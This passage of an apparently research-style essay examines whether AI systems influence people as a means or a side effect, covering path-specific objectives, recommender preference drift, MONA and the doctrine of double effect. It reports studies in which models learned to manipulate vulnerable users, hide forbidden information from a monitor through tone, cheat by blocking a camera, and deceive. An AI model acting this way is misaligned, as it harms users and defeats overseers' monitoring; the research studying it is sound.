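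Farquhar and colleagues state the criterion in reverse, saying that an effect is *not* identifiable if and only if there is *no* such variable. This seems to be a slip, because they then point to such a variable in their own graph as the reason experiments cannot identify their effects. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) agrees with the original criterion that identification requires there to be no such variable.

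The problem is easier to see with simpler numbers. Out of 100 users, 40 would be attentive to the plain reply and 60 to the vivid one. Attentive users recall the advice, become anxious and come back, and inattentive users do none of these things. The joint assistant earns 0.4 from the plain reply and 0.6 from the vivid one.

The effect through anxiety depends on the reward the system would earn if users' recall were determined by their attention to the plain reply and their anxiety by their attention to the vivid one. The system would then earn a reward only from users who would be attentive to both replies. If the 40% who would be attentive to one reply are all among the 60% who would be attentive to the other, it would earn 0.4. If the two groups do not overlap, it would earn nothing. Randomising the replies cannot reveal the overlap, because the researcher sees 40% and 60% either way.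 Controlling users' attention directly would not reveal it either, but only confirm that attentive users recall the advice and return.

The mixed assistant has the same graph but avoids the problem, because its reward would be 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52 however much the groups overlap. That is 0.04 more than it earns from the plain reply. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception to their result. The criterion therefore matters most for objectives that depend on a combination of effects, as a single score for a whole conversation might.

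Statisticians sometimes answer a slightly different question instead. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* (2026) handles a variable of this kind with interventional effects, which replace each individual's value of the mediator with a random draw from the group. In the attention example, we would give each user a level of anxiety drawn at random from those that follow the vivid reply. The joint assistant would then get 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, whatever the overlap. An experiment can identify this figure, but the figure leaves out the link between a particular user's attention and anxiety, which may be what a manipulative system would exploit.

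### Simulated users, reward models and model internals

AI developers have some advantages over medical researchers. They can simulate users, inspect the reward and run the same model repeatedly. Each of these could make path-specific analysis easier, but using them to tell whether a language model's influence on people is a means or a side effect is still largely a proposal.

Farquhar and colleagues note that path-specific effects are identifiable in simulation. A programmer can show both replies to the same simulated user and record the anxiety that follows each. But the result applies to real users only if the simulation represents them accurately, including in how it pairs a user's responses to the two replies. If a language model simulates the user, the programmer can keep the random numbers fixed and change only the assistant's reply. Even then, two simulators might generate every response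 with the same probabilities but use their random numbers differently. In the attention example, the groups might overlap completely in one simulator and not at all in the other. Both simulators would match all the data from real users, so nobody could tell which pairing was right.

Access to the reward model, a separate model that scores replies during training, would help an auditor examine the objective. The auditor could give it the vivid reply followed by either an anxious or a calm user response and compare the scores. This works only if the reward model receives the user's response as input, and many reward models score a reply before anyone has read it. In that case, no path in the graph passes through the user's actual anxiety, but this is no more reassuring than it was when the company rewarded predicted return visits.

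Mediation analysis inside a language model requires fewer assumptions about people. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some of its internal values from one run into the other, and observe how its output changes. Because they can repeat the computation exactly, they can observe both runs and do not have to guess how the two are related.

In principle, this would allow a cut test on the assistant's own model of its users. Researchers would look for the internal values that represent how anxious the vivid reply will make the user, replace them with those for the plain reply, and see whether the assistant still chose the vivid one. They would not need to know the training reward or measure anyone's anxiety. But they would have to show that those values represent the user's anxiety and that replacing them changes nothing else. Otherwise, the result would be as ambiguous as in the test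 where GPT-4 refused to translate instructions for C-4.

A negative result would also be hard to interpret. The assistant may not represent anxiety, like the version of the return assistant whose model left it out. Or the mixed assistant might represent anxiety and benefit from it, yet still send the vivid reply after the change. Researchers would therefore need to measure how strongly the model favoured the vivid reply before and after the change, as well as which reply it sent.

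## What happens when a system is trained not to use people's states as a means?

The cut test checks whether a system would still choose an action if its influence on a person no longer counted towards the objective. Developers can build the same cut into training, so that the system never earns reward through the person's state. Farquhar and colleagues call the result a path-specific objective. This objective removes the system's reason to influence the person, but also any reason to avoid influencing them. The system may still influence them as a side effect.

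### Delicate states and natural values

The method is meant for what Farquhar and colleagues call delicate states. A state is delicate if it is hard to write a suitable reward for and deliberate attempts to change it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example, because designers may have no defensible way to rank the possible beliefs, or may think it unethical for a system to promote any of them. The obstacle can also be legal, since a trading system that deliberately moves a share price may be manipulating the market.

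With a path-specific objective, designers don't have to say which beliefs are good. They calculate the reward as if the delicate state had a "natural" value, which the system's action cannot change:

```
ordinary objective       =  E[ U( action, delicate state as the action leaves it ) ]

path-specific objective  =  E[ U( action, delicate state at its natural value ) ]
```

Taylor (2016) described the idea before it was named, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. The example is an AI that maximises a reward signal but ignores any effect its actions have on the signal through the source code that computes it, so it has no incentive to rewrite that code.

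Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the natural value. A policy baseline simulates how the state would develop if a trusted policy chose the actions. For the health assistants, with anxiety as the delicate state, this could be users' anxiety after the plain reply. A state baseline uses a rule for how the state usually changes by itself, which could be a rule for how quickly worried people calm down. A fixed state keeps the current value, which is reasonable if the state changes little. Here, that could be users' anxiety just before they read the reply.

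The researchers consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation. A poor estimate still removes the incentive as long as it does not depend on the system's own action, but it can distort what the system learns. For example, the joint assistant earns reward only from users who both recall the advice and come back, and only anxious users come back. If its developer assumed that everyone is naturally calm, every reply would score zero and the assistant would learn nothing.

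### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method on a small puzzle. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. The agent has three possible actions:

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | reward 1, and the task ends | reward 1, and the task ends |
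| Take the short path | nothing happens | reward 10, and the task ends |
| Push the person | the person falls in, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. The modified agent's objective treats the person's position as the delicate state and fixes it at its current value. While the person is on the path, the objective therefore counts the path as blocked whatever the agent does. Pushing the person and then taking the short path scores 0, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1. When the researchers rescored both agents with a penalty of 11 for pushing, the ordinary agent got −1 and the modified agent still got 1.

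In this puzzle, designers could have included that penalty in the reward. The researchers chose an easy case to show how the method works, but they intend it for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

They then gave the modified agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. Once the person was in the river, the calculation started from that position. The short path now scored 10, and the agent took it. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for pushing. The agent takes advantage of changes it did not seek, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as desirable in many cases. It can do this only because the fixed value is updated before each decision. If the designers had kept the value permanently at "on the path", the agent would have gone the long way round even when the short path was clear.

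### The recommender simulation

Farquhar and colleagues' other experiment used a simulated recommender system, originally built by Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked on an article visited more often afterwards. Users also became more interested in the topics they saw, whether or not they clicked. Every 10 steps, the training process replaced the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful ones. This favoured recommenders that made their users more predictable.

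The researchers treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, on the grounds that a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. They changed only the score used to decide which recommenders to copy, calculating it from natural preferences instead of actual ones.

Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three kinds of natural value slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and no noticeable effect on loyalty. The policy baseline, which used random recommendations as the trusted policy, did slightly better than the others. The extra calculation added less than 15% to training time. An earlier method by Krueger and colleagues moves the recommenders to different users at every step, so that each recommender benefits less from the users it has changed. This method slowed the drift at first but led to more drift later, because it made the recommenders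 more accurate.

Preferences still drifted under every method, and even random recommendations caused some drift, because these users grow more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender keeps showing people their favourite topics and so strengthens those preferences, even if it gains nothing from the change.

### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. Removing the incentive to change a delicate state makes a system safe only if the state is also stable.

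They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because people already encounter influences in many directions and can think for themselves. But they know of no way to prove that a state is stable, though a single harmful example can show that it is not, as their own simulation does.

A system can also influence people systematically without having an incentive to do so. Suppose the articles users find most interesting, given their current views, are also the ones that would radicalise them. A recommender with a path-specific objective will still recommend those articles. Farquhar and colleagues credit *Counterfactual control incentives* with identifying this problem, which arises when a delicate state is statistically related to the system's utility. They call such effects incentivised side effects and leave them for future research.

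The recall and mixed assistants would cause this kind of side effect. As in the cut test, they would still send the vivid reply with anxiety held at the level the plain reply produces, and the vivid reply would still make 30 in every 100 users anxious.

A path-specific objective can also make matters worse. The cautious assistant with the larger penalty, whose reward is recall minus anxiety, normally sends the plain reply because it earns 0.40, while the vivid reply earns 0.30. With anxiety held at its plain-reply level, the vivid reply would score 0.60. The assistant would switch to it and make 30 more users in every 100 anxious, because the new objective doesn't penalize the added anxiety.

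A developer who could write that penalty would not need a path-specific objective, but the same problem arises when the protection is less obvious. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender whose users enjoy clickbait at first and then lose trust in it. A system that took this loss of trust into account would have a reason to avoid clickbait. If the system instead judged its recommendations by the preferences users would have had without it, it would ignore the loss and keep showing them clickbait.

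Their example of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that judging outcomes by natural preferences can also lead a system to influence people. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he tried it. An assistant that judges outcomes by his present ambition, which he would have kept without its help, will push him into poetry. His preferences then change, but the assistant keeps encouraging him even though he is unhappy.

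### Penalising every change

Another approach is to penalise changes in people whether or not the system benefits from those changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They first trained a recommender to maximise engagement over many steps, and it pushed users' preferences into a narrow region where their choices were more predictable.

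They then added two terms to the reward. One measured how engaging users would have found their chosen items under their initial preferences, and the other measured this under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. Users still chose items according to their actual preferences, so a recommender that changed those preferences could lose reward.

| Engagement judged by | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
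|---|---|---|
| Users' actual preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Actual engagement fell by about 30%. The sum more than doubled, but the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum, so the increase is not independent evidence that users were better off. Preferences also visibly stayed closer to where they would otherwise have been, which is more informative.

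The next table compares this approach with a path-specific objective for the health assistants. Each cell gives the vivid reply's score, then the plain reply's. The penalty is 1.2 for each user whose anxiety differs from what it would have been after the plain reply, which lowers the vivid reply's score by an average of 0.36 per user.

| Assistant | Ordinary reward | Path-specific objective | Penalty of 1.2 |
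|---|---|---|---|
| Recall assistant | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.44, 0.60 |
| Return assistant | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.14, 0.20 |
| Mixed assistant | 0.90, 0.64 | 0.84, 0.64 | 0.54, 0.64 |

With the penalty, all three assistants send the plain reply. In every 100 users, 30 more stay calm, but 20 forget advice they would otherwise have recalled. The result also depends on the size of the penalty. A penalty of 0.8 would stop the recall assistant, which causes anxiety as a side effect, from sending the vivid reply. It would not stop the return assistant, which uses anxiety as a means and gains more from the vivid reply.

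Carroll, Dragan and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. They also warn that a recommender penalised only for departures from users' initial preferences would act to keep those preferences from changing. A complete ban on influence is stricter still, and in most of the examples in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper it would leave the system unable to do anything.

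That paper also gives a reason why there may be no general formula that solves the problem. Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would come to want more of them. Diana is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she would be glad of the nudge after exercising. Many people would forbid the influence on Bob but allow the influence on Diana. The two cases are mathematically identical, so a rule based only on the structure of the problem must treat them alike.

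### Path-specific objectives and shielding

Designers can instead try to block only the kinds of influence they object to. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compares path-specific objectives with shielding, which checks a system's behaviour against a safety rule and replaces any behaviour that breaks it. The shield starts from a policy known to be safe and adopts a better-performing one only if it passes a test for deception.

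In one of the two games, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and an opponent wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 for not being attacked and 1 for acting according to its type, which means defending if strong and retreating if weak. Always defending hides the signaller's type and earns an average of 2.9, compared with 2.8 for honest behaviour. The signaller learned to always defend when nothing prevented it. Both methods made it behave honestly. The path-specific objective did so by ignoring any reward that came through the opponent's decision.

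In the other game, the signaller knows a number and the other player has to guess it. The signaller usually earns reward when the guess is right, but one time in ten it can earn more by misleading the other player. With shielding, it learned to report the number truthfully. With the path-specific objective, it learned nothing, because influencing the guess was its only way to earn reward.

A tutoring system would have the same problem if its developers treated students' beliefs as delicate. The recall assistant would too if recall were the delicate state, because both replies would then score 0.60. Developers who use path-specific objectives must therefore be able to separate the states they want a system to influence from those they want to protect.

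Shielding avoids this difficulty but needs a definition of the forbidden influence. Sahbane and colleagues' test counts a signal as deceptive only if the signaller *intends* to influence the other player's decision, so a signal that misled someone only as a side effect would pass. The experiment was also very small. The other player's strategy never changed, and the shield could check every possible situation, which would be impractical in a realistic setting. Sahbane and colleagues do not know whether the method reliably finds good policies.

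### Tests on language models

Language models can learn to use people's states as a means if training rewards it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from that year, to win positive feedback from simulated users. In one task, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. By design, those who tried it enjoyed it and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try it. In another task, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, and the model learned to identify them and behave normally with most others.

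The researchers tried to correct the behaviour without removing the incentive. Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced the harm only slightly, although it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Having another model filter out problematic conversations worked better but sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) change the incentive instead. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, rewards each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. It doesn't pass rewards from later steps back to earlier ones. They prove that the agent then has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. Unlike a path-specific objective, the method doesn't require developers to name or measure a delicate state.

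The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in a simulated loan office. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to accept or reject the loan. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It did not learn to do this with MONA, but the hints returned when the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of having a fixed copy of the model make the decision.

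Here the model was influencing its own later decision, not a person. MONA also leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer, and it cannot stop a model from flattering users if a single flattering reply earns immediate reward. For the return assistant, the result would depend on what the overseer approved. An overseer who considered only the quality of the advice would give no credit for making users anxious, but one who accurately forecast return visits would still favour the vivid reply.

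Good approval may be hard to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a simple grid game in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. In data released with the original study, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained one. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have needed more training.

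*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) uses a method closer to substituting a natural value, but it protects the model's answers from pressure rather than protecting people from the model. While a language model is answering, the method adjusts the model's internal activity towards what it would have been without the pressure, which might come from a prestigious source, for example. The aim is for the model to resist pressure but still respond to evidence. A model trained only to resist also resisted pressure worded in ways it had not seen before, but it almost completely stopped responding to genuine evidence.

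## Does it matter morally whether an effect is intended or foreseen?

Path-specific objectives stop a system from using a person's state as a means but allow it to change that state as a side effect. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether causing harm as a means is morally worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Much of the debate concerns the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good even though it would be wrong to cause that harm as a means to the same good.

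### The doctrine and the two bombers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits Thomas Aquinas with introducing the doctrine. Aquinas argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. In Joseph Mangan's version from 1949, an action with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

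- The action is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

The standard example compares two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The tactical bomber destroys a factory, foreseeing that the raid will kill just as many civilians nearby. The doctrine forbids the terror raid but can permit the tactical one.

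The doctrine of double effect permits the tactical raid only if the military gain is great enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor who gave someone with kidney stones a fatal amount of morphine could not excuse it by calling the death a side effect of pain relief. Michael Walzer adds that agents must try to reduce the harm they foresee, even if this means accepting some risk or sacrifice themselves. Some critics think that principles like these fully justify an action without the doctrine, which adds nothing.

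### Quinn on using people

Quinn (1989) argues in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* that harm used as a means is harder to justify than harm that is only foreseen, because the agent presumes that the victims are available for the agent's purposes. A terror bomber's plan depends on the civilians being there, whereas a tactical bomber's plan would work just as well if they had all left town.

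Quinn therefore distinguishes direct from indirect agency. In harmful direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and they come to harm as a result. All other harmful agency is indirect. Quinn doesn't think direct agency is always wrong, but he thinks it needs a greater benefit to justify it than indirect agency does. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) builds a secular version of the doctrine on the same distinction.

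Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, objects that people can act for the reasons Quinn finds offensive even when they perform acts the doctrine is supposed to permit. If those reasons make an act wrong, they make these acts wrong too. Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, asks whether the tactical bomber, who supposedly does not treat civilians as means, treats them as ends.

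### Judging the act and judging the agent

Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon argue that an agent's intention generally doesn't determine whether an act is permissible, though it can affect what we think of the agent, for example by revealing a fault in the agent's reasoning. In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) defends the relevance of intention against such arguments, which he estimates have probably made double effect a minority position among moral philosophers.

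Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether it is permissible to bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. She thinks it would be odd to reply that this depends on whether the pilot would be aiming at the facility or the children, as if the pilot had to look inward for the answer. The reasons for and against the raid are facts about the world, which are the same whatever the pilot intends. McMahan replies that conscientious pilots usually form an intention only after deciding whether a raid is permissible, so they would have no intention to examine. But a pilot who already plans to kill the children to spread terror can ask whether it is permissible to bomb *for that reason*, and McMahan's answer is that it is not.

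In Scanlon's example, a woman saves the life of a man she hates, only because his death would enrich his heir, her political rival. She is surely permitted to save him. Scanlon thinks that people cannot choose what to see as a reason, so he rejects the objection that she ought to save him for a better one. McMahan points out that wanting to limit a rival's campaign funds is not wrong. The example therefore shows that an act can be permissible without an admirable motive, which defenders of double effect can accept, but not that an act is permissible when its aim is wrongful.

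Frances Kamm makes the objection from the victims' side. If the tactical bomber may drop the bombs, the terror bomber's victims cannot object to the same raid by pointing to anything that affects *them*. McMahan answers with a case about killing and letting die. Suppose I may let a murderer kill a stranger because saving him would break several of my bones. It still seems wrong to shoot the stranger first so that surgeons can use his organs, although he would be no worse off. If that is wrong, people can have rights that depend on facts about the agent.

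This reply works only against people who accept the difference between killing and letting die, as Kamm and Thomson do in many cases. McMahan also limits how much one person's intentions affect what others may do. On his view, a commander with a justified target is permitted to send a skilled pilot who wants to kill the children instead of a well-meaning one who would probably miss, even though the skilled pilot acts wrongly.

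### Do the civilians have to die?

Bennett raises a different problem, about what counts as intended. Suppose we ask each bomber, "If you had believed that no civilians would die, would you have been less likely to go ahead?" The terror bomber should answer yes and the tactical bomber no, but they give these answers on only one reading of the question.

If the bombers come to believe that the raid will kill no one but change no other belief, both still go ahead, because the terror bomber still expects morale to fall. If they also change every belief that follows from this one, both call off the raid. The terror bomber no longer expects morale to fall, and the tactical bomber infers that a raid with no deaths must have missed the factory. To distinguish the bombers, we must change their beliefs about the deaths and the effects of those deaths, but not about what causes them. An intervention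 in a causal graph works the same way, changing a variable and its effects but not its causes.

Bennett accepts that this separates the two intentions but sees no moral significance in it. Both bombers would be glad to hear that many civilians had died, the terror bomber because of what the deaths will cause and the tactical bomber because they show that the bombs hit the target. If civilians survived the raid, only the terror bomber would have a reason to bomb them again. But that difference matters only when the outcome is uncertain, and defenders apply the doctrine even when the deaths are certain.

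Bennett then argues that even the terror bomber need not intend any deaths. The plan requires only that the civilians' bodies be "inoperative" for long enough to make people believe they are dead and so help to end the war. If the civilians came back to life afterwards, the plan would still have worked. The bomber knows that they will not, but the plan does not depend on their staying dead. By the same reasoning, an arsonist who wants insurance money intends the building to be in ashes only until the insurer pays.

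Philippa Foot had noticed a similar difficulty, known as the problem of closeness. In her example, a fat man is stuck in the entrance of a cave, trapping explorers behind him as the water rises, and they have a stick of dynamite. They could hardly claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect. Foot suggests that his death is too close to what they intend to count as unintended, but admits that the line is hard to draw. Bennett replies that nobody has explained what "too close" means or why it should matter.

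Another reply is that the bomber makes the civilians seem dead by killing them, so the killing is a means after all. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, thinks this would rule out too much. Suppose my only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower. Followers of Aquinas want to say that I intend only to stop the attacker, but on this reply I would also intend his death as the means of stopping him. Someone who justified self-defence on other grounds could accept that result, so the objection is strongest against the doctrine's traditional defenders.

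Quinn responds by changing the doctrine so that the deaths need not be intended. The terror bomber certainly intends the bombs to explode among the civilians, and because the explosions kill them, this is enough for harmful direct agency. But the new definition also covers some acts that seem harmless, such as calling people for jury duty, which deliberately involves them in something that restricts their liberty. Quinn therefore applies it only to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the intention.

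McMahan objects that this restriction excludes some bad acts from Quinn's doctrine. Suppose I ask my rich uncle to go out in a storm and close my car windows, hoping that lightning will kill him so that I inherit his money, and it does. My request violates none of his rights, so the doctrine treats it no differently from an innocent request.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that the problem of closeness returns. They imagine a bomber whose final approach creates an optical illusion that convinces the enemy the city has been destroyed. The approach also releases the bombs automatically. The civilians contribute nothing to the illusion, so this bomber's agency appears indirect, but killing them seems just as hard to justify.

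### Splitting a variable

The formal definitions have the same problem, because their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose we divide the anxiety of the return assistant's users into a feeling of dread and a wish for reassurance. The vivid reply causes both in the same 30 users in every 100, but only the wish for reassurance brings them back:

```
One variable:    reply ──> anxiety ──> return visit ──> utility

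Two variables:   reply ──┬──> wants reassurance ──> return visit ──> utility
                         └──> dread
```

In the one-variable model, the assistant still intends the anxiety. In the two-variable model, the plain reply scores as well as the vivid one if the wish for reassurance is guaranteed, but guaranteeing dread does not change the plain reply's score. The assistant therefore intends only that users want reassurance. Their dread, probably the worse part of the experience, now counts as a side effect, even though the assistant's behaviour and its users' feelings are the same in both models.

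An experiment could sometimes show which model is better. Researchers might relieve users' dread with a breathing exercise and see whether the users still wanted reassurance. If they no longer did, dread would be on the causal path to the return visit and would count as a means in both models. But if wanting reassurance is part of what we mean by anxiety, the choice between one variable and two is partly about how to describe a single state.

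Bennett's argument about time is harder to answer with an experiment. Suppose a user comes back the next day but stays anxious for a month, and the assistant earns reward only for that one visit. Anxiety after the visit cannot have caused it, so a model with a separate variable for each day classifies almost the whole month of anxiety as a side effect.

The doctrine depends on treating the deaths and the destruction of the factory in the tactical raid separately, even though they occur together. We therefore can't keep the doctrine and also refuse to split a variable whenever its parts always occur together. Bennett also gives an example in which splitting an effect by time seems right. A politician breaks up a trade union to prevent a strike in December, knowing that the union will never recover. The politician seems to intend the union to be out of action in December and merely to foresee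 that it will stay that way.

Quinn's definition doesn't require deciding whether dread is separate, but it no longer distinguishes the two assistants. Each assistant gets users to read a frightening reply because this serves its objective, and reading it harms some of them. This includes the recall assistant, because users must read its vivid reply to remember it. Both assistants' conduct would therefore count as harmful direct agency if frightening users in this way violated their rights.

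Modellers' existing opinions of a system may also influence how they model it. Joshua Knobe's psychological research suggests that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of that result. A modeller who disapproves of an assistant might be quicker to put its users' distress on the path to its reward. Analysts could guard against this by choosing the variables before they know which assistant they are assessing, and by reporting whether splitting the variables in a reasonable way would change the finding.

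### "In order to" and "because"

Kamm distinguishes doing something *in order to* produce an effect from doing it *because* the effect will occur. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) discusses an example in which you want to give a party for fun but would not do so if you had to clean up alone. You expect your friends to feel indebted and help. You give the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Kamm calls the principle based on this distinction the doctrine of triple effect.

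Kamm defends turning the trolley in the loop case, where the five survive only because the trolley hits the man on the side track. Thomson had used that case against double effect, arguing that an extra bit of track could not make turning the trolley wrong. On Kamm's account, you turn the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front, and you do so because it will hit the man and therefore not loop around to hit them from behind. Liao finds this implausible, since you have just as much reason to protect the five from behind as from in front. McMahan does not share Thomson's intuition and sees little difference between turning the trolley in the loop case and pushing someone in front of it.

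Kamm's distinction also explains why two formal tests disagree. If your friends were certain to feel indebted whether or not you gave the party, you would still want to give it, so the guarantee test implies that you do not intend their indebtedness. But if the party would not make them feel indebted, you would not give it, so their indebtedness is decisive in the cut test.

An AI system could fit the same pattern. Suppose an assistant earns reward for recall and loses 0.3 for each complaint. Nobody complains about the plain reply. Everyone who stays calm after the vivid reply complains about its tone, but anxious users don't complain. Half the users stay calm after the vivid reply, so it earns 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, while the plain reply earns 0.60. Guaranteeing anxiety would not improve the plain reply's score, so the assistant does not intend the anxiety. But if the vivid reply made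 only as many users anxious as the plain one does, 80 users in 100 would complain, the vivid reply would earn only 0.56, and the assistant would send the plain one.

This assistant benefits from frightening people into silence, but the guarantee test does not count their fear as intended. Liao's main objection to Kamm applies here too. Even if you do not give the party in order to make your friends feel indebted, you still seem to be manipulating them, and asking them for help would be more respectful. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) defends the moral importance of Kamm's distinction by linking permissibility to how actions form the agent's character. That would be a reason to treat the host differently from someone who gives a party to put people in their debt, but it would not show that the guests had no grounds for complaint.

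### Double effect in software

Several researchers have programmed versions of the doctrine. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) expresses it as logical conditions that a theorem prover can check. The action must not be forbidden, its net benefit must exceed a threshold, the agent must intend some good effect and no bad one, and no bad effect may be a means to a good one.

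The program identifies a means by removing every statement about the things involved in the bad effect and checking whether the good effect still follows. In one simulation, a switch diverts a trolley from two people towards a third. The two would survive even if the third person weren't there, so the program counts the death as a side effect and permits the action. In the other, someone pushes the third person in front of the trolley to stop it. Without that person the two would die, so the program counts the death as a means and forbids the push.

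Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that this test works less well when the two effects involve the same things. That would be a problem for the health assistants, because a user's anxiety and recall both involve the user. Removing every statement about the user would remove the recall as well. If the user recalled the advice after becoming anxious, the program would wrongly classify anxiety as a means, even for the recall assistant.

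The program also needs the agent's intentions as an input. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill it, so only the other complies with the doctrine. An outside checker would therefore need a utility function for the effects, the system's intentions, and a list of the actions the system considers forbidden. They conclude that it is impossible to verify compliance if a system reveals only its inputs and outputs. A checker who asked the system about its intentions would have to rely on it to answer honestly.

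*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) uses causal models instead. Someone must supply the possible actions, their consequences, the equations connecting them, the value of each action and consequence, and the intentions behind each action. The software then checks five conditions similar to Mangan's. It treats one consequence as a means to another if the second would not have happened without the first.

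In one of their examples, a care robot lies to an elderly man, telling him that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He exercises, and his health improves. If the modeller assigns a negative value to the man's false belief, the lie is impermissible because it uses a bad effect as a means to a good one. If the modeller assigns the negative value to lying itself, the lie is impermissible because the action is bad. If the modeller assigned a negative value to neither, the software would permit the lie.

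## Does the distinction between means and side effect fit trained systems?

Programs that apply double effect need someone to specify what the agent intends. When the agent is a trained AI system, that person must first decide which objective counts. It could be the reward from training, the goal the system learned, the goal in its prompt or the purpose of its developers. The same effect can be a means to one of these objectives and contribute nothing to another.

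### Four objectives for one coin

The CoinRun agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) are a simple case. They received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else, but they learned to run to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agents' skills carried over to levels with the coin elsewhere, but the intended goal did not.

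Our example is the moment when an agent gets the coin in a training level. CoinRun has no prompts, so for one row of the table we imagine an agent that takes instructions and a player who tells it to buy a shield that costs one coin.

| Whose objective | What it is | Status of getting the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 10 points for the coin | End |
| Learned goal | Moving right | Side effect |
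| Goal in the prompt (imagined) | Buying a shield | Means of paying for the shield |
| Developers' purpose | Showing that a capable agent can pursue the wrong goal | Means of showing that the agent is capable |

Definitions of manipulation differ in the same way. An instrumental control incentive depends on the utility of the task, which is usually the training reward. Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of the agent's own utility and beliefs, which is closer to a learned goal. Akbulut and colleagues put the goal in the prompt, while the European Commission considers what the provider intended or could have foreseen.

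The training reward helps explain why a behaviour developed, but it can be a poor guide to what a system will do in new conditions. Success rates can also mislead. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way still got the coin in 59% of levels after the researchers moved it. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.5% of levels, so the trained agent's success rate is weak evidence that it was looking for coins. It may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

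Learned goals can depend on small details of training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it in new levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the right-hand fifth of each level was enough to produce this effect. Two companies could therefore use the same reward and produce systems with different goals.

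A goal or incentive in the prompt may not affect behaviour. In four tasks, Zaman and colleagues described an incentive in words without changing the payoffs or decision rules, and the models behaved as before. But stated incentives may matter in some settings. Models playing customer-service agents lied in about a quarter of conversations when the prompt gave them a business incentive.

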